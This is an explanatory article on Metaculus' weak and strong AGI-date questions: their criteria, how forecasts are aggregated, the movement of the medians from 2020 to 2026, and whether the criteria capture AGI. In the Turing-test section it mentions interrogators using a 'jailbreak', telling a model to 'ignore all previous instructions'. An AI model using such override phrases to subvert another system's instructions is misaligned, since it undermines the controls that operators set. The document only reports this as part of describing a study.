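# Metaculus AGI-date questions as a barometer for AI timelines

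## What do the two Metaculus questions ask, and where does the date come from?

Metaculus is a forecasting site whose users put probabilities on future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. Two of its questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define differently but which roughly means AI that can match humans at most cognitive tasks. The "weak question", open since 18 January 2020, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The "strong question", open since 23 August 2020, drops the word "weakly" and sets harder tests. Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into a single community prediction. People often use its median date as shorthand for AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

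On 6 December 2026, the median forecast for the strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. The median is the date by which the pooled forecast gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The newest available quartiles, the dates by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%, come from a Metaculus listing of 26 October 2026. It gave the strong question a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The weak question, which was still open and had about 1,800 forecasters, had a median of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The same figures were circulating on 26 July, so the October listing may be up to three months out of date. Both of its medians were still much earlier than those of 20 June 2026, which were February 2033 for the strong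 question and 23 June 2028 for the weak one.

### A forecasting site with no money at stake

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which its *FAQ* describes as a platform that aggregates predictions and keeps score for thousands of forecasters. Metaculus asks people for probabilities directly, so it isn't a prediction market, though people often call it one. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and forecast without staking anything. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* cites yearly leaderboards, tournaments with cash prizes or medals, and the wish to be right as reasons people take part.

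Metaculus also differs from an opinion poll because every question is supposed to have an answer that outsiders can check. "When will AGI arrive?" has no such answer until someone operationalizes it by writing conditions that a system either meets or fails to meet. These conditions are the resolution criteria, and the date in the headlines is a forecast of when a system will satisfy them.

### The conditions of the weak question

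Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests, all of them meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

- The system must "reliably" pass the kind of Turing test that judges used for the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, and its silver award, which no program ever won, was for fooling the judges in text alone.
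- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each item is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can pin down. If the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, a reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of human test-takers on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. It has to work from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
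- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The game gives out rewards so rarely that a program learning by blind trial and error can play for a very long time without finding out what works.

"Anthony" is a username, presumably that of Aguirre himself.

### The conditions of the strong question

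Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written extensively on AI timelines, posed the strong question seven months later. Here the bar is what "at least some humans" can do. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves most of the wording as it stood on 26 February 2026. The four conditions are:

- A two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants, and to do their best to unmask the machine.
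- General robotic ability, which the system shows by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. It gets suitable mechanical hardware and instructions written for people, and must then work on its own.
- An average of at least 90% across all the tasks in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This is the test generally known as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Older versions of the condition also demanded at least 75% in every single subject.
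- At least 90% on the interview-level problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every one of the problem's test cases.

The largest difference between the two questions is that the strong one requires assembling a model car. Software alone could satisfy the weak question, but assembling the car takes a machine with something like hands, so the strong question's date is partly a forecast about robotics.

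The question opened in August 2020, but its condition specifies a "circa-2021" model kit and includes APPS, which came out in 2021. Part of the list must therefore be newer than the first forecasts. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens, though its administrators can make them when they see a need. Comparing a 2020 forecast with a 2026 one means comparing forecasts of slightly different things.

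### One system, and who judges it

Both questions require "a single unified software system". A company could not satisfy the weak question by training one program for the SAT and another for Montezuma's Revenge, then putting both behind a shared menu. Even if four different systems each passed one of the tests, the question would stay open. The system has to be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays. In the strong question, the equivalent example is a system that can talk about the model car while assembling it. This requirement is meant to exclude bundles of specialized parts, not to add a separate test of introspection.

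Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They follow the resolution criteria, which the FAQ likens to a legal contract, and give little or no weight to the background text. A system widely called AGI would therefore leave the strong question open if it could not build the car. The administrators still have some discretion. A single demonstration is enough for the adversarial Turing test, but only if they consider the test well designed, and they will also accept a test that is "sufficiently similar" to the one described. They can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if the wording proves unworkable, and in either case nobody gets a score.

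On "when" questions, forecasters predict the day a system meets the criteria, which can be well before the day administrators rule on it. Either AGI question could therefore resolve to a date that has already passed.

### From individual forecasts to one date

According to the Metaculus guide for forecasters, users enter a forecast by dragging sliders to shape a bell curve over the range of possible dates. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. One curve is often too simple for a question like AGI, so users can combine up to five and choose how much weight each one gets. For example, someone who thinks that present methods will probably succeed around 2029, but that AGI won't arrive until the 2040s if they stall, might use one curve for each case. Users can also place probability beyond the end of the range. In August 2025, the pooled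 forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 2.3% of its probability after the year 2200.

To pool the curves, Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It then numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus combines the weighted curves into one distribution, and the headline date is the median of that distribution.

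A toy case with five forecasters shows how much the order matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each puts all their probability on a single year. Forecaster A predicted first and E last. The weights e^√1 to e^√5 are 2.72, 4.11, 5.65, 7.39 and 9.36. Dividing each weight by their sum, 29.23, gives the shares in the third column.

| Forecaster | Year | Share of weight at first | Share after A reaffirms |
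|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 9.3% | 32.0% |
| B | 2031 | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| C | 2033 | 19.3% | 14.1% |
| D | 2036 | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| E | 2040 | 32.0% | 25.3% |

Counting up from the earliest year, A, B and C together hold 42.7% of the weight, and D takes the total past 50%, so the community median is 2036. If A then enters 2029 again, A's forecast becomes the newest and everyone else's moves down one place. A and B now hold 41.3% of the weight and C takes the total to 55.4%, so the published median drops three years to 2033, although nobody has changed their mind.

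Metaculus encourages this kind of return visit with a button, introduced in *now you can reaffirm your predictions*, on the grounds that the aggregate should improve when recent forecasts reflect what people currently think. That seems right, but it also means the date can shift because of a change in who has visited lately.

No single forecaster has that much influence on the real questions. By the FAQ's rule of thumb, when a question already has N forecasters, about √N of them need to predict or update to change the community prediction substantially. For the strong question, with 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people. Under the weighting formula, if all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 60 or so would carry half the total weight.

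Old forecasts lose weight over time, but on the AGI questions they rarely expire. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. The weak question opened in 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200, so its limit is about 18 years. A forecast from the opening week would therefore stand until around 2038 unless its owner withdrew it or had chosen a shorter limit.

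### Reading the median with its quartiles

The October figures for the strong question give a 25% chance that a system meets the conditions before 26 March 2028, a 25% chance that this happens between then and 8 November 2030, and a 25% chance that it happens between November 2030 and October 2036. The remaining 25% covers any later date and the possibility that it never happens.

Reporting only that "the forecast is 2030" leaves out the spread, which is at least as informative as the median. A crowd could give that median whether it was nearly certain of 2030 or had very little idea. The Metaculus crowd is closer to having little idea, with the middle half of its probability covering eight and a half years. The spread is also lopsided, with the lower quartile about two years and seven months before the median and the upper quartile almost six years after it. This is typical of forecasts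 about when something will first happen, because the event can come only so soon but can be delayed without limit. A government that wants to be ready in three cases out of four would plan around the lower quartile, in 2028, while an investor who wants the same odds that the technology exists would plan around the upper quartile, in 2036.

The quartiles don't show whether the dates are spread out because each forecaster is unsure or because confident forecasters disagree. If half the weight were on 2027 and half on 2040, the median would fall on one of those two years, and hardly anyone would consider the years in between likely.

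The weak question's lower quartile, 23 September 2026, has already passed. Some of the probability before that date may come from forecasts that nobody has updated, and some from people who think a system has already met the conditions and expect the administrators to say so later. A reader who is sure that nothing had qualified by 23 September should discard that quarter of the probability and rescale the rest. The new median is the date at which the old distribution reached 62.5% (the discarded 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date is between September 2027 and November 2029, later than the published median.

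## How has the forecast date moved since 2020, and what moved it?

Both medians are far earlier than they were at the start of 2022, but neither moved steadily. The weak question's median moved later by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021, earlier by about nine years in April 2022, gradually later from 2023 to mid-2026, and then earlier again. The strong question's median moved later by about three years during 2025 and earlier by about three years during 2026. On 6 December 2026 it was within eleven days of its February 2025 date.

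### The record, and which question it refers to

Most figures from late 2024 on come from copies of Metaculus' own pages. Earlier figures come mainly from posts and articles of the time, many of which refer only to "AGI" without specifying the weak or strong question. The blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives 2036 for the "first AGI", but its list of tests includes the math SAT and Montezuma's Revenge, so it means the weak question. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum thread, reports a fall from 2042 to 2036. The thread must also be about the weak question, because The Decoder's 2023 news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts that question's median a year earlier at October 2042 and the strong question's at mid-2057.

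*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, a blog post from 19 April 2022, names the weak question. Its author later changed the date in the title to 2029. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, gave only rounded numbers of years until each date. The strong question's figures for July and September 2022 come from a Metaculus forecaster's online comment, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records its March 2026 figure.

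Comment counts suggest that the last listing to show both medians dates from October 2026 rather than July. The weak question gained 52 comments in the nearly eight months before 20 June 2026, and another 65 by the time of the listing. The commenting rate would have had to rise eightfold for the listing to date from July, but only slightly more than double for October.

| When the forecast stood | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
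|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | – | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
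| 19 April 2022 | 2033 | – | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 | forecaster's comment |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | forecaster's comment |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| Later in 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | – | Anthony |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
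| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Anthony |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

### The fall of 2022

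The obvious explanation for the April 2022 fall is that AI had improved. Google announced PaLM, a large language model, at the start of that month. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, the commenter Greg Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had moved the date later, to 2047, because GPT-4 hadn't appeared, and then earlier because they saw PaLM as its equivalent. Another commenter pointed out that the new date was still later than the November 2020 date, and argued that anyone who took the fall seriously also had to explain why the crowd had grown less optimistic over the previous year and a half.

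In May 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster on the weak question explained afterwards that their main doubt had been whether anyone would combine language and game playing in one system. If researchers didn't find that exciting, the question could stay open long after the task had become feasible. Gato removed that doubt, and the forecaster moved from 2034, when the crowd was at 2042, to 2026. Much of that eight-year change was about what researchers would choose to build, and it was only partly about how capable AI was. Gato can't explain the April fall, because it came out a month later.

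New forecasters were also arriving. One participant in the April thread noted that the weak question had grown from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month, and another counted about 60 joining in a few days. If the 70 newcomers also held the 70 most recent forecasts, Metaculus' current weighting formula would give them about 87% of the total weight, although they made up a fifth of the crowd. Some existing forecasters presumably updated in the same weeks, which would lower that share. We can't tell from the median alone whether it moved because existing forecasters changed their minds or because newcomers had expected AGI sooner all along.

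The influx is a good explanation for the sudden fall but a poor one for why the date stayed down. By the time The Decoder published its 2023 article, the weak question had 747 forecasters, more than twice as many as in April 2022, and its median had dropped to January 2026. Most likely, the new models changed people's expectations and the rush of attention made the forecast reflect that change within days.

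The strong question looks noisier. Between July and September 2022, its median moved from June 2036 to July 2043, and it's hard to think of an AI setback that summer that would justify a seven-year delay. It's also unclear when its forecasts first started moving earlier. A commenter under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thought this happened in December 2021, before PaLM or Gato. Another replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and mentioned the growing interest around then in chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning).

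### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Between February and October 2025, the strong question's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares repeated forecasts by well-known researchers and the Metaculus community, using a roughly shared definition of AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, while only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier.

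AI progress didn't slow down in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) tracks it using the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% reliability. It had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster growth, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, and the very large jumps hadn't come. Forecasts should change when progress differs from what the forecaster expected, so timelines can lengthen even in a year when progress accelerates.

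Some of the lengthening came from changes in method rather than from news. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before full automation.

The group reversed direction in the spring and moved its forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company, if forced to choose, would keep over all its human software engineers. Both forecasters moved mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two had expected. FutureSearch found that everyone in its comparison who updated between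 January and April 2026 had moved to an earlier date.

The Metaculus crowd took longer to shorten its timelines. The strong question's median moved from September 2032 in March to February 2033 in June, and the weak question's median was eight months later in June than it had been the previous October. Both medians then fell sharply between June and October, the strong question's by more than two years and the weak question's by almost ten months. By then the AI Futures forecasters were hardly moving, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The crowd may have been catching up with evidence that others had acted on in the spring, though the timing alone can't prove it.

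Specialists' forecasts moved sharply again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many other people reconsidering their timelines after the report.

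Metaculus now lists the AI Futures post among the key factors on the strong question's page. The post came out two weeks after the October listing, so it could have contributed only to the last part of the year's decline, when the forecast moved from November 2030 to April 2030.

Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. METR's evidence is about how much AI speeds up AI research. It doesn't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often think a shortage of data from other fields will hold it back. The objection matters more for the strong question, because faster research would bring the model-car test closer only if it also led to better robots.

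### From 50 years to five?

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, popularized the claim that in four years the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years to five. The five-year figure is right for early 2025, when the strong question's median was April 2030. The 50-year figure is harder to match, because 50 years from 2020 is 2070, later than any median in the table. The weak question's median was about 30 years away in early 2020 and 12 years away that August. The strong question's was about 35 years away in early 2022.

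80,000 Hours called the figure a mean in one place and a median in another, which may matter. In February 2021, forecasters gave the weak question a 10% chance of taking more than a century. A tail like that adds at least ten years to the mean wait, whatever the median is. The figure could also come from the strong question's first months, which the table doesn't cover.

The fall also looks larger when measured in "years away", because a fixed date gets a year closer every year. From August 2020 to December 2024, the weak question's median went from about twelve years away to two. The passage of time accounts for more than four of those ten years, and the forecast date itself moved only five or six years.

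Whether the forecast date has moved earlier or later depends on the starting point. For both questions, it is earlier now than at any point the table lists from 2020 to 2022. But the weak question's median has moved later since March 2023, from around mid-2025 to September 2027. 80,000 Hours also noted a reversal on the strong question, where the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance each moved later by two years over the year to February 2026.

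*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, repeats the 50-to-five figure in a footnote but gives more weight to the shift toward earlier dates across surveys of AI researchers, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. In one survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The shift across methods doesn't depend on the 50-year starting point, and it makes it unlikely that the fall on Metaculus was due only to who chose to forecast there.

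### Why the trend should not be extrapolated

In March 2023, Leong asked whether the falling forecast dates were the "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning a signal clear enough to make people act. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the history of the strong AGI question and found that the forecast date had moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. At that rate, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A second fit, which used only forecasts from 2022 onward, showed the date moving 16 years earlier per year, so the two would match on 31 October 2023.

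Both dates passed without a resolution. Three weeks after the later one, the strong question's median was June 2033. There was already reason to doubt the fits, because dropping the data from before 2022 had been enough to move the date by two years. Another commenter suggested that the same points fit a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by a roughly flat line, which has no crossing date.

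Metaculus has also tested whether people can predict future AGI forecasts. In *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), it asked what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed in April 2022, the crowd's median answer was May 2035, with a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. This is only one case, but the crowd's median was off by almost five years on a prediction made just over two months ahead.

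Predicting that the median will move is much easier than predicting which way. In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed some credit for having implied that the Metaculus date would drop again. A forecaster replied that this was no achievement, and gave an 80% chance that the strong question's median would shorten by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would lengthen by five. Both happened, as the median went from June 2036 to July 2043 and then back to March 2038. The Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) was 0.04 for the first prediction and 0.0225 for the second. Both are very good, since zero is perfect and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. But the predictions deserve little credit, as the forecaster had said in advance, because anyone who had watched the median swing could have made them.

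### Why a rational forecast can keep receding

FutureSearch noted that good Bayesians, people who revise their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives, shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2031, and knows that a test result next month will raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%. The two outcomes must be equally likely for them to average 40%. If the increase were more likely, the forecaster should already be above 40%. A visible trend in the probabilities therefore suggests that someone could have updated sooner.

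This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median date. Suppose the chance that a system meets the criteria is 29.3% in any year, provided none has done so yet. The chance that none has succeeded is 70.7% after one year and 0.707 × 0.707 = 50% after two, so the median is two years away. If a year passes without success, the same odds apply and the median is again two years away. The published date is now a year later, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

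The probability of success by a fixed date shows no error in the forecast. At the start, the chance of success within two years is 50%. After one year, there is a 29.3% chance that success has already happened, which makes the probability 100%, and a 70.7% chance that it hasn't, which leaves 29.3%. The average is 0.293 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.5, the same as at the start. The only reason the median appears to drift in one direction is that people stop asking once the event has happened.

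For over three years, the weak question's forecasts behaved much as if the chance of success were a constant 29.3% a year. The median was a little over two years away in March 2023, about two years in December 2024 and October 2025, and two years in June 2026. The quartiles fit less well. A constant chance puts them ten months and four years away, but in June 2026 they were under five months and almost six years away. The crowd gave more probability than the simple model both to almost immediate success and to a long wait.

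The receding date is also only weak evidence that forecasters were too optimistic. If the chance of success was 29.3% a year, there was about a 32% chance of no success between March 2023 and June 2026. Another three years without one would lower that to roughly 11%, and the optimism would become hard to defend. By 26 October 2026, however, the median was only about ten months away, so forecasters were no longer just moving the date later as time passed.

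## Would meeting the criteria mean that AGI had arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted, neither gave a definition or a test. Metaculus's two questions include both, and they are still open. That is only limited evidence against Huang and Brockman, because nobody seems to have run the tests for several of the eight conditions.

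### Where the eight conditions stand

| Condition | Question | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test | Weak | Models have passed shorter and easier tests |
| Winograd schemas | Weak | Models have reached the score |
| SAT mathematics | Weak | Models have reached the score, but outsiders can't check the limit on training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Weak | Unclear, since GPT-4o scored zero in 2025 but newer models play long games much better |
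| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Strong | Apparently no attempt |
| Model car | Strong | Apparently no demonstration |
| MMLU | Strong | Models have reached the score |
| APPS | Strong | Probably within reach, but no known score for a 2026 model |

Models reached three of the exam scores years ago. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder version of the Winograd test, and GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MMLU in 2024. These were three different systems, but one current model could almost certainly get all three scores.

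The SAT condition limits how many SAT exams can be in a model's training data. Developers train on much of the public internet and rarely disclose what their training data contains. A model could answer every question correctly and still fail the condition, or meet it without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

The main obstacle for APPS is that developers have moved on to harder programming tests, so they have little reason to publish a score under the question's rules.

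Montezuma's Revenge may still be beyond general models. A specialist program, Go-Explore, got through the game years ago, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored zero, against 4,753 for a human. It worked out that it had to fetch the key, but couldn't carry out the moves. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble in newer models on 20 other Atari games. Models often misjudged which way an object was moving, even though the game paused while they thought. Programs trained for a single game came first on 14 of the 16 games that could be compared.

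Long games are no longer a problem in themselves. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, described how GPT-6 Astra finished NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, in 37,140 turns on its third attempt, using software it had written to play the game. NetHack waits for the player to move, so it doesn't test timing. From these results, I think quick, precise control is probably a bigger obstacle than planning a route through 24 rooms.

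They don't settle the matter, because the criterion allows 100 hours of learning, while Fu and colleagues gave each model 30-second runs and no training.

Robotics is improving quickly from a low base. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't get a robot dog to do any of a set of tasks on its own. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them in under ten minutes. Berman, Ilie and colleagues have since put language models in control of a robotic arm and a simulated humanoid as well (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026). Assembling the small parts of a model car is much harder, and in this case there is probably no result because current systems can't do it.

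### What a Loebner Silver test requires

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

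The interrogators were students and paid online participants, and they made small talk in 61% of games. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Expert judges would presumably use these tactics from the start.

The Loebner finals gave judges more time. According to a 2023 forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, there were four judges and four rounds, and each judge had 25 minutes per round to question one bot and one human. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and later ended the contest, so someone now has to decide what "a Turing test of the type that would win" means.

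On a lenient reading, Jones and Bergen's result might be enough. The Metaculus administrators, however, interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", because past Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Jones and Bergen's test, which was five minutes of small talk with students, doesn't meet that description.

The word "reliably" also matters, because one contest with four judges is weak evidence. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would have a one-half probability of picking it as the human, and it would fool at least two of the four 69% of the time (11 of the 16 equally likely outcomes). A machine that judges picked only 36% of the time would still fool two or more in about 45% of contests. A convincing test would need many more contests.

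Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025 because the prize had ended. The weak question can avoid the same outcome, since it requires only a test of the same type, but someone still has to organize one.

### The case that the criteria are too weak

80,000 Hours objects that the strong question doesn't test whether a system can work on its own for long periods or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the exam questions take minutes.

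A developer could also train a system specifically to meet the listed criteria. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve the name AGI. Only a handful of people traded on it, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because a rigid model that can't acquire new abilities might still qualify.

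The usual reply is that one unified system has to do everything, and a system that can chat, pass exams and play a video game must be fairly general. This answers the objection that a bundle of separate programs could meet the criteria. It is a weaker answer if a developer trains a single neural network on all the listed tasks together, much as DeepMind trained Gato on hundreds of tasks, because such a network is unified in every ordinary sense but might be poor at anything outside its training.

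The Turing test is the better protection, because nobody can train for every question a hostile judge might think of. But it only shows whether a machine can match a person in conversation. A machine doesn't have to produce a new theorem to pass, because the human contestant can't produce one either. Meeting the strong criteria would be good evidence of broad, human-like competence over a couple of hours, but much weaker evidence that the system could replace a researcher or run a project for a month.

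### The case that they are too strict

80,000 Hours also makes the opposite complaint, that the strong question is too demanding because it includes robotics, which may come later than the ability to do remote jobs.

The Turing tests could also cause delays. To pass, a capable model has to hide its knowledge, make human mistakes and answer questions that its developer has trained it to refuse. A judge can expose most commercial chatbots by asking for help with a chemical weapon, because they politely refuse and lecture the judge. One trader on Manifold argued that a result could come years late, because somebody has to bother to run the test and somebody has to build a frontier model that will pose as human. Finding somebody to run the test is a real problem, but building the model looks easier than the trader suggests, given how much a short persona prompt helped GPT-4.5.

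Both Metaculus questions stayed open through the mathematical advances of late 2026, which are a good test of the two objections. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

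80,000 Hours worried that a system could meet the criteria without having new insights. In mathematics, AI had new insights before it met the criteria, so a Metaculus question that is still open doesn't mean that AI has yet to make major discoveries. But the mathematical results don't establish that the model behind them was an AGI. Mathematics is an unusually favorable field for AI because mathematicians and computers can check a proof far more easily than a business plan or a medical hypothesis.

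### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

The medians are forecasts of when the criteria will be met only if forecasters have those criteria in mind. Some may instead be forecasting "AGI" as they understand it. Critics have complained about this for years but have not been able to say how common it is.

In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029. The weak question's median was 19 months earlier, although it requires passing a Turing test and meeting three other criteria. Either forecasters thought that a Loebner-type test would be much easier than the long one, or many of them weren't thinking about the administrators' strict reading.

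Metaculus's October 2026 listing gave a median of 28.1 months (quartiles 8.45 and 117) between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Adding 28.1 months to the weak question's median of 3 September 2027 gives January 2030. The strong question's median was 8 November 2030. Taken at face value, these medians put superintelligence ten months before a machine that meets the strong question's criteria, which include assembling a model car.

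But medians don't generally add up like this. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each of the three published dates for weak AGI is equally likely, and so is each of the three published gaps. There are then nine equally likely dates for superintelligence:

| Weak AGI arrives | Gap of 8.45 months | Gap of 28.1 months | Gap of 117 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2026 | June 2027 | January 2029 | June 2036 |
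| 3 September 2027 | May 2028 | January 2030 | June 2037 |
| 1 November 2029 | July 2030 | March 2032 | August 2039 |

The median of the nine dates is July 2030, six months later than the simple sum, because long delays exceed the median delay by more than short delays fall below it. Using only three values leaves out the extremes. Smooth curves fitted to the same quartiles put the median at around 2032, well after the strong question's median.

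That calculation assumes that the gap is independent of when weak AGI arrives. If an early arrival tends to come with a short gap, as many people with short timelines believe, the median moves back towards January 2030. Even then, a lag of ten months isn't absurd, since somebody would have to build the robot and run the tests. Only 357 people had forecast the gap, against about 1,800 for the weak question, so the two medians also come from different groups. The comparison is a reason to be careful with the dates, but it doesn't prove that forecasters ignore the criteria.

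### Two forecasts with other definitions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This definition involves neither robots nor a Turing test. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

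The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance moves the median to roughly 2057, where the panel's distribution reaches 62.5%. The strong question's median was around the start of 2033 at the time.

The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias in other forecasts by AI experts.

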